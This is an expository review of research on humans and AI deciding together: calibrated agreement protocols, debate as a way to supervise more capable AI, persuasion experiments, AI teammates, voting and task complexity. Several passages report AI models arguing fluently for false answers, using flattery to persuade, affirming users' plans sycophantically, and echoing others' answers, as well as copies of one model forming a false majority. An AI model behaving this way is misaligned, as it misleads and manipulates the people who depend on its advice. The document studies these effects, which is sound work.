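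*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of perfect rationality and shared starting beliefs, which doctors and AI models don't meet, with a weaker one called conversation calibration. The AI states a probability, the doctor replies with another, the AI revises, and so on until the two are close. The true outcome becomes known before the next case. The AI is calibrated in conversation if, across all the cases in which the doctor has just said 40% and the AI replies 60%, the event happens 60% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. The doctor's replies to the AI must meet the same condition.

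Calibrated replies reduce error by a predictable amount. On average,

squared error of the reply = squared error of the estimate it answers − squared distance between them.

In the example, the doctor's estimate of 40% has an average squared error of 0.28, and the AI's estimate of 60% has one of 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two estimates.

This is also why the exchange has to end. Whenever a reply differs from the previous estimate by more than ε, the error falls by more than ε². If more than a share δ of cases were still in dispute after k rounds, the average error would have fallen by more than k × ε² × δ. It can't fall by more than 1, so k must be less than 1/(ε²δ). For agreement to within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases, the worst case is 1,000 rounds, far longer than any consultation. If the two sides only name the action they favour, such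 as a treatment, the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values, where ε now measures how much worse one side thinks the other's choice is.

Two sides can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose each knows the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the two results match. Both say 50%, agree at once and stop, although together they could answer with certainty. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules this out. Whenever some rule using the pooled information would beat always guessing the average, a rule using one side's information alone must beat it too, if only slightly. The coin example fails this condition because neither toss is any use alone. Where the condition holds, the final estimates are, over many cases, about as accurate as the best rule in a given class that uses both sides' information. For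 perfectly rational parties, the estimate they agree on is always at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything the two sides know.

The theory assumes that both the AI and the person are calibrated. Given enough past outcomes, Collina and colleagues can make the AI calibrated whoever its partner is, but nobody can do the same to a doctor, and people tend to give advice too little weight. If only the AI is calibrated, its reply will still be at least as accurate, on average, as the doctor's estimate before it. But the reply may be no better than the AI's own first estimate, and the doctor's next estimate may lose the improvement.

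### Lists of candidate answers with stated requirements

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* describes a protocol that assumes nothing about how the person reasons. The person proposes a list of possible answers with a message, and the AI replies with its own list and message. They repeat this until the person stops, after which the true answer becomes known. Users set two requirements in advance:

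- The AI should seldom drop the right answer when the person's list contains it.
- The AI should often supply the right answer when the person's list lacks it. (The paper calls this complementarity, in a narrower sense than beating both parties.)

Users also decide what counts as having the right answer, such as having it on the latest list, on the last two lists or on any list so far.

The AI gives each candidate a probability p and includes it if 1 − p is below a cut-off. Candidates on the person's list have one cut-off and all others have another, so an unlikely diagnosis may stay on the AI's list because the doctor named it. After each case, the system adjusts each cut-off:

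new cut-off = old cut-off + η × (error − target)

The error is 1 if the AI broke the requirement and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the step size. With a target of 5% and η at 0.1, each error raises the cut-off by 0.095 and each case without an error lowers it by 0.005, so 19 cases without an error cancel out one error. Over T cases, the error rate can exceed the target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). After 1,000 cases that is 1.1 percentage points, so the error rate is at most 6.1%.

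This guarantee holds no matter how the person behaves, but it covers only the AI's list, so the person may still decide badly. It also doesn't limit the list's length, so an AI that listed every possible answer would meet both requirements.

The researchers tested the protocol on 50 people, who counted shapes in cluttered images over 1,000 trials. Participants saw each image for one second and gave a range of three numbers. They then saw it again for half a second, together with the AI's list, and revised their range. In one version of the system, people whose range included the right count abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's list kept it and in 35.3% when the list dropped it. In another version, people whose range missed the right count added it in 35.8% of trials when the AI listed it and in 6.4% when it didn't.

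Some of this difference may arise because both the person and the AI tend to go wrong on harder images. However, participants were randomly assigned to three versions with different targets, and those with the stricter targets abandoned fewer right answers and recovered more missed ones. No group received only one round of advice, so the study can't show what the second round added.

### Debate before a human judge

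Deliberation works only if the person can weigh the AI's arguments. Debate is a protocol for questions on which the AI knows much more than the person. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a judge chooses between the answers. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would give an honest debater the advantage. Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it.

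In studies up to 2026, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, compares several protocols with 507 human judges. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each question, participants chose between a true and a false statement. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words, and participants chose again. Each person judged only one debate.

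There were five conditions:

- In consultancy, one copy of the model argued for an assigned statement and the participant asked questions.
- In the standard debate, participants answered the same question before and after.
- In the transfer debate, participants answered a different question on the same topic afterwards.
- In human deliberation, groups of two to four people read the debate, then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator.
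- In hybrid deliberation, one person read the debate and then discussed it with two weaker models, each of which argued for one of the statements.

The researchers also calculated what majority votes would have decided, using the answers people gave in the standard debate and human deliberation conditions. In a weighted version, more confident judges' answers counted for more.

| Protocol | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
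|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Standard debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Transfer debate | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Human deliberation | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Hybrid deliberation | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the gains for the standard debate and the two votes were statistically significant. Consultancy did about as well as could be expected, since an adviser that argues for the true statement half the time misleads people as often as it helps them.

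The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates its effect. By the second column, participants in the standard debate, human deliberation and hybrid deliberation groups had all done the same task of reading a debate. Their gains were 16, 11 and 4 points, an average of about 10, and the standard debate group happened to start well below chance.

Most of the gain for voting also comes from the debate. After the debate, the people whose answers went into the votes were right 61.3% of the time individually, and their majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence helped a little more, because more confident judges were more accurate. Those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the pool.

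Discussion after the debate added almost nothing. The experiment also tested AI judges, and discussion could lower their accuracy. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. On panels whose judges were all the same model, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up their answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Requiring consensus can therefore eliminate correct minority views, which a confidence-weighted vote would still count.

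### What a discussion can gain

Other experiments have found large gains from discussion. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students discussed exam questions with GPT-4 Turbo or in groups of three, and AI models discussed questions among themselves. All of them answered alone before the discussion and again after it.

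The researchers propose that discussion helps when one party tends to be right where the other is unsure. They use only the first answers to estimate the potential gain. In the student-AI pairs, the stronger partner (usually the AI) had low confidence on 106 of the 561 questions analysed. It was right on 24.5% of these, while the weaker partner was right on 67%. Taking the weaker partner's answer on just those questions would add 45 right answers and raise accuracy by 8 percentage points. The potential gain is zero if the weaker partner is not more accurate at any level of the stronger one's confidence.

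| Group | Potential gain (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and AI (stronger partner) | 8.0 | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Three students (majority) | 2.9 | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| Two AIs (stronger partner) | 0.0 | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Three AIs (majority) | 0.0 | 78.0% | 78.5% |

The weaker partner in the student-AI pairs improved much more, from 52.6% to 81.5%. Students who answered the questions twice without discussion barely improved. The groups of three students gained more than they could have by just choosing between their first answers, so they may also have worked out some questions together.

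The measure separates kinds of group better than it predicts a particular team's gain. Across 56 groups, it reduced the squared error in predicting that gain by only 9%. The settings also differed in their questions, language and answer format, so the table can't isolate the effect of including a person.

It is also unclear how much talking with the AI helped beyond seeing its answer. Students chose which questions to discuss and tended to pick the hard ones. On 774 other occasions they saw the AI's answer without a proper discussion, and their accuracy rose from 76.7% to 90.8%. The AI was right on about 90% of those questions, so there was little to discuss.

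Sheffer and colleagues' account may explain why discussion did so little in the debate experiment. The judges were laypeople who had all just read the same debate, so they had little to tell one another. Medical students, by contrast, remember different parts of the subjects they have all studied.

### Persuasion without knowledge

In one of the published conversations, the student had the right answer, but the AI gave a wrong one with maximum confidence. The student accepted the AI's answer and became more confident.

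Jones, Wong and colleagues studied this danger in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the AI to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether true or false. The answers it argued for in the first four conversations gave it a track record, and in the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer.

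The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the AI. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. Participants either had a conversation with the AI or saw only a line stating its answer. Some learned the correct answer after each question, and others didn't. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

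| | Conversation | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, AI right four times before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, AI wrong four times before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, AI right four times before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, AI wrong four times before | 48% | 16% |

Overall, conversation was about two and a half times as persuasive as a bare answer. Without feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The same was true in the earlier experiments for questions on which participants were unsure. Without feedback, 89% of them accepted the final answer when the AI had always been wrong, and 90% did when it had always been right. With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%.

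Feedback on an AI's accuracy protects people only partly. It taught them to distrust a bad adviser, but those who had seen the AI get four answers right gave up a correct belief more often than those who had seen no results. They took its record as a reason to accept whatever it said next. People also trusted the AI highly from the start and lost trust only after seeing it make mistakes.

The conversations did help people somewhat in telling the AI's true answers from its false ones. In the no-feedback groups of the third experiment, on the first four questions where the AI disagreed with the participant, people in conversation accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. People who saw bare answers accepted 25% and 32%. Discrimination, in the signal-detection sense used for single-shot advice, was about 0.9 in conversation and no better than zero for bare answers, but people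 in conversation were also much more willing to accept any answer. Extra rounds can therefore help people both accept true answers and reject false ones, or make them worse at one of these, depending on how often the AI is right. The advantage for true answers disappeared when participants knew too little to spot a mistake, which is when people are most likely to ask an AI.

Written explanations can have a similar effect without a conversation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they increased people's reliance on the AI, largely in cases where it was wrong.

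In the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, an AI persuaded people in 83% of conversations, while human advisers given the same instructions did so in 65%. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. A person's hesitation or weak argument may reveal that a claim is false, whereas the AI could argue fluently for either side. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success, and people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking hard) resisted persuasion best.

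These results show what an AI can do when told to win, a harsher test than ordinary use. The AI had no such instruction in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study with 572 participants. Those making decisions chose how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity if they won. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but average donations were similar: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance.

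The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When asked directly how it would split the money, the model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. An AI that adapts its view to users is unlikely to lead them far from their own opinion, but they can also learn little from it. That is another reason to record the AI's answer before it sees the person's.

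Feedback is hard to get where it matters most. A biopsy result may take days, a bad investment may take years to show, and many disputes never get a clear answer. This also limits the formal protocols, because both the calibrated exchange of estimates and the adjustable lists depend on learning the truth after each case.

### Building on the person's own reasoning

An AI can comment on a person's reasoning without recommending an option, which avoids the risk of talking them into its recommendation. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared this approach with ordinary advice. Twenty-one people chose among 31 investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old investing for about ten years. One AI recommended funds. The other asked participants to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then inserted its comments in bold into their text. For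 example, it might point out that two funds they had chosen for variety tend to rise and fall together.

The commenting AI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, but it took more mental effort and gave them fewer new ideas. The study had few participants, so the difference in portfolios is weak evidence that the commenting AI leads to better decisions. Participants split evenly over which AI they preferred.

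Larger decisions can also benefit from an AI that gathers and organises information. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study in which pilots had to choose an airport to divert to. The pilots were more accepting of an AI that kept showing relevant facts and constraints than of one that recommended an airport, and they were less likely to make a mistake by following it. They decided faster when they had both kinds of help.

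How much is lost when the AI withholds its own answer depends on whether the person or the AI is the better judge. An AI that only comments is limited to the options the person has thought of, which matters little for a portfolio because there is no single right answer. In diagnosis, a doctor who has not thought of the right disease may need the AI to name it. To get the benefits of both approaches, the AI could comment on the doctor's reasoning first and then give its own diagnosis, though none of these experiments tested that order.

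## The AI as a member of the team

An AI teammate is an attempt to get from a machine some of the coordination that colleagues develop over many decisions. Two radiologists who have shared an office for years, for example, each know which shadows worry the other, fetch old scans before the other asks, and split the day's list without much talk. A dialogue with an AI, by contrast, ends with a decision, and the next case usually starts from scratch.

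### What makes a teammate

The usual definition of a team comes from research on people. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, defines a team as a group whose members have their own roles, depend on one another's work and pursue a common goal. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but they aren't teammates because neither takes on a role or acts by itself. Scouts who each report to an officer and get separate orders aren't a team either, because they don't need one another.

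In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) take four degrees of dependence from the psychology of teams, and each roughly matches one of the protocols for the chest scan.

| Dependence | How the members work | Nearest protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each contributes without interacting | Vote |
| Sequential | One must act before the next can | Advice |
| Reciprocal | Two members go back and forth | Dialogue |
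| Intensive | All members work together as a unit | Teamwork |

Unlike a discussion, intensive work requires the members to have a shared mental model, meaning roughly the same picture of the task, the equipment, who does what and what each of them is good at. They also have to act unasked when they see a colleague needs something, and change their own work when a colleague is overloaded or the plan changes. All this takes time to develop, and many definitions of a team require it to last beyond one interaction.

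Researchers use the term much more loosely than that. Hughes and Habli read 252 papers in full and set aside 111 that used "human-AI teaming" to mean only the performance of a system containing people and an AI, without describing how the two worked together. They sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, in some of which the AI is closer to an assistant than a colleague, and doubt that findings from one type apply to another.

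### Teammate or tool

The National Academies committee's main argument for treating AI as a teammate is that coordination matters more as machines become more capable. A system that acts by itself for long stretches has to show people what it is doing, learn what they need and take over when they can't cope. Decades of research on crews and surgical teams describe how people do this, and the word "teammate" directs designers to that research. The committee admitted that the AI of 2022 fell well short of its criteria, but saw value in stating them so that engineers could aim for them. It also argued that a teammate need not be human or an equal. Soldiers, for example, have long worked with dogs and sea mammals, which have narrow skills and no authority over people.

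Shneiderman (2021), in *Human Centered AI*, wants designers to build "supertools" and "active appliances" instead of teammates, and sums up his position as "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on the subject, gives several reasons. Computers can't bear legal or moral responsibility, so calling one a partner blurs who must answer for a mistake. Calling it a partner also encourages designers to copy people when a machine could do something better. One team built a rescue robot that sent text messages describing what its camera saw, although the operators would have learned more, and faster, from the video. People who expect a colleague also feel let down when the machine doesn't behave like one.

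His other reason, that people are the creative force and machines only amplify them, has held up worst, because generative models now supply many of the ideas.

Both sides want people in charge, and the committee, like Shneiderman, considers it misleading to give an AI human-like features. They disagree mainly about adaptation. Shneiderman wants users to be able to anticipate what a device will do. An AI that learns a radiologist's habits and changes what it flags may become more useful to her but harder to predict. The committee sees the same danger, since it doubts that a human-AI team will outperform the person or the AI working alone unless people can understand and predict what the AI does.

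### An equal vote and an equal voice

Most experiments on AI in groups have the group make one decision rather than work together for months. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) went furthest in treating the AI as a full member in *Competent but Rigid*. They formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI called AESER, to rank three school essays for a prize.

1. Each member read the essays alone for up to 15 minutes and wrote down a ranking.
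2. The members presented their rankings in random order.
3. They questioned one another for up to 15 minutes. AESER could ask questions as well as answer them.
4. Each member voted separately, and the majority decided each place.

A neural network produced AESER's scores and picked out the sentences that had most affected them. A hidden researcher chose when AESER spoke and which prepared reply it gave, because no system at the time could follow a live conversation. AESER asked a question only after about five seconds of silence.

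Nine of the ten committees ended with AESER's original ranking, but this doesn't show that AESER dominated the discussion. In eight of the nine, at least one teacher had arrived at the same ranking alone, so it already had two of the three votes before the discussion. The discussion may have changed the outcome in at most two committees. In one, both teachers gave up their own rankings for AESER's, and in the other, AESER changed its ranking after the discussion with the teachers.

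Pressure to conform seemed to play a part. In seven committees, one teacher agreed with AESER and the other didn't, and five of the seven dissenters changed their minds. They mostly credited the other teacher's arguments, but one said she began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. Half of the teachers found AESER more credible because it had introduced itself as trained on about a thousand essays. The study had no committees of three people for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this conformity a third teacher would also have caused.

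The teachers liked having AESER on the team more than they liked talking with it. All but one rejected the statement that the decision would have been better without it, and twelve said its questions made them think again. One pointed out that the AI, unlike colleagues who defer to senior teachers, had no one to fear. But the two people on each team mostly talked to each other. AESER couldn't respond to an argument or say whether an essay was off-topic, and it sometimes raised subjects the others had finished discussing. Eleven of the 20 teachers would have preferred it as an assistant. Eight supported giving it an equal vote, five firmly opposed this, and the rest wanted conditions such as a smaller weight or a long trial period.

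A current language model can do most of what AESER couldn't. It can answer the question somebody asked, keep track of who argued what, and change its ranking for a stated reason. This flexibility brings other problems. In the trial with physicians, a model echoed the answers it had received, and the persuasion experiments showed how well a fluent model can argue for a mistake. The procedure that Zheng and colleagues used partly guards against both, because every member, including the AI, records a ranking before hearing the others. A better model wouldn't satisfy every opponent, though. One teacher objected that she had taught these pupils to write, and that a machine giving different marks would weaken her control over her own teaching.

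### Outvoted by two machines

In those committees people held two votes out of three, but in *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave AI two of the three votes. Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 175 engineering students each designed a bridge over 30 rounds with two AI teammates, Alex and Taylor. In every round, all three proposed a change to the structure and voted for one of the proposals. The program carried out the winning change, and the student saw whether it had made the bridge better or worse.

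Students did not react strongly to losing a vote when the result was good. Their self-confidence was a poorer guide, because it didn't depend on whether the group's choice had been better than their own. One weak AI was enough to make the whole team perform worse.

To see why, suppose that a person answering a yes-or-no question is right 75% of the time, each AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

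| The two AIs | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Both right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 88.0% |
| Two copies that always give the same answer | 80.0% |
| One right 80% of the time, the other 50% | 77.5% |
| One right 80% of the time, the other 30% | 70.5% |

In the last case, the person would do better alone. In the second, the person's vote never changes the result because the copies always form a majority. Equal votes therefore give people an equal say only if the AI members differ from one another, and two agents built on the same language model may not differ much.

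The students also learned after every round whether the vote had been right, an advantage most committees lack. Even with this feedback, people can draw the wrong lesson. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of research on engineering design, reports that people often blame themselves for an AI's poor performance. This lowers their confidence, and they keep following bad guidance.

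### Several people with one AI

Most organisations are more likely to add one AI to a group of people than one person to a group of AIs. Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared such groups with individuals in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot, which gave 13 right answers and six wrong ones. Its first nine answers were all right, to build trust. For each puzzle, everyone first answered alone for a minute. Then 22 students had two minutes to consider the AI's answer on their own, while others worked in teams of four. Some teams saw the AI's answer and discussed it for two minutes. The other teams talked for one minute, gave a group answer, and then had another minute to consider the AI's answer.

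| | Members' first answers, combined | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 68.4% |
| One person with the AI | – | 69.1% |
| Team that saw the AI's answer first | 57.9% | 78.9% |
| Team that talked first | 50.0% | 75.0% |

Individuals ended up about as accurate as the AI, while teams did better than it. Natali and colleagues conclude that deliberation among peers is still the strongest boost to performance, but their error counts make this doubtful. The teams that talked first gave 76 answers. Combining the members' first answers by confidence gave 38 errors. Errors fell to 32 after the teams talked, then to 19 after they saw the AI's answer and had another minute to talk. The second drop was more than twice the first. The team may have added some resistance to bad advice, since the teams that talked first followed the AI into fewer mistakes.

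The evidence is thin. Neither team result differs significantly from the AI's (p = 0.11 and 0.30). The paper reports six teams, although its totals fit seven. With only three or four teams in each arm, a single good team could produce the difference between the two orders.

Doctors can also pool their judgements without meeting. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, had 32 pathologists and trainees look for dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours, first alone and later with an AI's suggestions. The researchers then drew random groups from the AI-assisted readers and counted a cell as dividing only if most of the group had marked it.

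| | One reader with AI | Majority of three readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked cells that were really dividing (precision) | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Share of dividing cells found (recall) | 81.7% | 84.3% |

The images contained 88 dividing cells. At these rates, one reader finds about 72 of them and marks 15 others by mistake, while the majority finds 74 and marks eight others, so the majority mostly improves on one reader by making fewer false alarms. This fits another result from the study. Voting raised by about 31% the rate at which people correctly kept their own answer when the suggestion was wrong, but raised by only about 9% the rate at which they correctly accepted a right suggestion.

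As with Condorcet's jurors, a majority vote helps only where most readers would be right alone. If each reader independently rejects a wrong suggestion only 40% of the time, a majority of three rejects it 35% of the time. A suggestion that would mislead most readers will therefore mislead the panel more often than a single reader. Gu and colleagues also used three full readings per image, while the tie-break vote usually takes fewer than one and a half.

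### How many AIs a group can absorb

As AI agents become cheap, an online discussion might include many of them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members paired off at random, described the same abstract shape in writing, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody knew who was human. Over time, a group tends to settle on a common description, and the researchers measured how similar the members' final descriptions were.

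| AI agents among the 24 | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | AI agents (possibly by chance) |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents helped people to agree, probably by adapting to them. With eight or twelve agents, neither side adapted fully, and the group stayed divided. With 18, the group agreed again, but this time people adapted to the agents. Groups with few agents described a sitting rabbit, while groups with many listed triangles and squares. The agents began with similar wordings because they all ran on the same model, and they changed them less from round to round than people did. As a result, people kept seeing much the same description.

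People in the group with 18 agents were less satisfied with its final description than people in the group with three. In other groups, people were reluctant to copy partners they thought were machines, but in the group with 18 agents they were not. Chen and colleagues suggest that people were conforming to whatever had become normal.

The task had no right answer, so the experiment measured agreement but not accuracy. The thresholds may also apply only to the model tested. When the researchers replaced the eight agents with a smaller version, which stuck less consistently to its own wording, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

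Decisions with something at stake show a similar pull. In an experiment that recorded people's opinions five times while they talked with several AI agents, *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) reports that agents who all agreed changed people's minds fastest on questions of fact. A minority of agents that kept dissenting had less effect at first but sometimes a deeper one later. A designer could use dissenting agents to keep an objection under discussion in a group that agrees too easily. Someone could also create a false majority by running many copies of one model, even though ten copies provide little more evidence than one. In the October 2026 debate experiment, by contrast, people who discussed the question with two weaker models gained little, perhaps because those models argued for opposite answers.

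An AI can shape a team's thinking without persuading its members. According to *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, teams adopted an AI assistant's vocabulary, including its terms for side issues, even when they considered it unhelpful and did not trust it. Since shared words are part of a shared mental model, this influence matters more for a team that stays together than for a committee that meets once.

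### Cooperative games and drone crews

Researchers often study continuous teamwork through games, where they can record every move. A favourite is Hanabi, a card game in which players build ordered stacks together for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in a partner's hand. They therefore have to infer a partner's intentions from which hint the partner gives and when.

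*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) begins by reporting games between existing Hanabi programs. One program averaged 24.2 with a copy of itself and 13.5 with unrelated programs. Another, built on common human conventions, averaged 23.3 with a copy and 10.4 with unrelated programs. The unrelated programs included one that moved at random, which lowers the averages with them somewhat. A program trained with copies of itself learns habits that only the copies understand, so a person who joins it is in the same position as an unrelated program.

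They then had 241 people play with eight of the programs and rate them. The score that a person and an AI reached together predicted only weakly how much the person liked that partner. Better predictors were how varied the AI's moves were and how often it made moves that looked plainly good or plainly foolish, such as discarding a card it knew it could play. A likely reason is that every move in Hanabi is also a message, and the messages of a partner who seems irrational are hard to interpret. Training an AI only to raise the score may therefore produce a strong partner that people don't want.

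It is less clear whether people should get the AI partner they want, since they may prefer one that loses more. But in long-term work, people can stop using a partner they dislike, and then the score no longer matters.

An AI that communicates well but doesn't anticipate what its teammates need can disrupt the whole team. The National Academies committee describes experiments, published in 2016 and 2018, in which software took one of the three places in a crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software communicated well enough in a restricted form of English, but it didn't pass on information before the others needed it, as a good crew member does. Its human partners had to ask, so the crew took longer to deal with each target. The people then also began to wait to be asked before sharing information with each other, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

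The same line of work found that when the software demonstrated good coordination by passing information at the right moment, the human members learned to do the same. Coaching of this kind also improved teamwork in drills for reviving patients whose hearts had stopped.

### Professional teams

Two large field experiments from 2025 tested AI in professional work. In one, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas for their own business units in a one-day workshop. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, as the company's own teams do. Expert judges scored the proposals, and the table gives the gain in quality over one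 person without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

A human partner added 0.24 without the AI but only 0.02 with it. Pairs with AI therefore reached 0.39, not the 0.61 they would have reached if the gains from the colleague and the AI had added up. On average, the chatbot replaced what the colleague contributed. It also supplied missing expertise. Without AI, the researchers proposed technical solutions and the commercial staff proposed commercial ones, while with AI both proposed a balanced mixture. A second person still helped with the best proposals, as pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ones in the top tenth.

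The chatbot was hardly a teammate by the stricter definition, because it answered only when people asked, had no role of its own and was available for only a day. The experiment is better evidence that talking with a chatbot can stand in for a colleague on open-ended work than that AI can be a member of a team.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the AI more freedom. They randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. Partners shared an online workspace where the agent could chat and edit the text and images itself. In the first version of the paper, people paired with an agent produced 60% more per person and wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. Because a human-AI pair has only one person, two people working together still produced more in total, by a ratio of 2 to 1.6.

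The researchers then ran the advertisements online, where they appeared about five million times. Advertisements from human-agent pairs and all-human pairs performed about equally well. People who worked with an agent sent fewer social messages and spent less effort on editing text directly, so part of the gain came from leaving out the talk that keeps a human team together. Leaving it out does little harm in a task that lasts under an hour, but this experiment doesn't show how it would affect a team that has to work together for a year.

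The little evidence on longer work is less encouraging. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, teams designing truss bridges with AI help began ahead of teams without it but lost their lead, and some fell behind. A one-day workshop would show only the early lead. The strongest teams suffered most, because they had more to keep track of and were too confident in what the AI gave them.

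How an AI shares the work over time may affect whether people get better at it. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* describes an experiment in which the AI teammates' share of the team's resources changed as the work went on. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI took over more and more, but they could get better at the task when it gradually gave up its share. An AI with a lot of influence also made the work feel more demanding, even though the AI was doing more of it.

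## How the kind and complexity of a task limit the choice

Three radiologists can vote on how to read a chest scan, but a drone crew can't stop to vote each time its target moves. Even when the person and the AI are both accurate, a method of combining their judgements can fail if the task lacks something the method needs, such as answers in the same form or cases that can be decided separately.

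### Three sources of complexity

Researchers still use Robert Wood's 1986 account of task complexity. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) summarises the three sources of complexity it describes. Component complexity is the number and variety of steps and pieces of information in a task. Coordinative complexity is how much these parts depend on one another. Dynamic complexity comes from changes in the world during the task.

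A loan application with 20 entries has more component complexity than one with five. The extra entries hardly change how a vote works, because each judge decides alone and the answer is still yes or no. They matter more when the AI advises a person, who has to check its answer against more information than they can keep in mind. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023), a survey of 127 studies, cites an experiment in which people had more trouble spotting an AI's errors when they saw more features of each case.

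Voting on whole answers works poorly when each answer has many parts. Suppose a treatment plan consists of ten yes-or-no choices, and a doctor and an AI are each right on 90% of them, with independent errors. The doctor's whole plan is right only 35% of the time, and the two plans are identical only 14% of the time. If a second doctor were consulted whenever the plans differed, this would happen for 86% of patients, and the second doctor's plan would usually differ from both. Voting on each choice separately works better. A majority of two doctors and the AI gets each choice right 97.2% of the time and the whole plan right 75% of the time.

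That solution fails when the choices depend on one another. Suppose a hospital can operate on a patient today only if a theatre and an intensive-care bed are both free, and two planners and an AI disagree about which are free.

| | Theatre free? | Bed free? | Operate today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second planner | Yes | No | No |
| AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

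Each of the three gives consistent answers, but the majority answers contradict one another. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The hospital could count votes only on the last question or only on the first two, but the two methods give opposite decisions.

Dependence between parts of a task also rules out simple delegation, which needs cases or subtasks that one side can finish without knowing what the other has chosen. If the AI picks the theatre slot and a planner picks the surgeon, the AI may choose an afternoon when that surgeon is away. A single round of advice has a similar weakness. Once the planner rejects one part of the AI's schedule, the rest may no longer work, so the AI has to revise it and the planner has to check it again. The case for dialogue therefore gets stronger as the parts depend more on one another.

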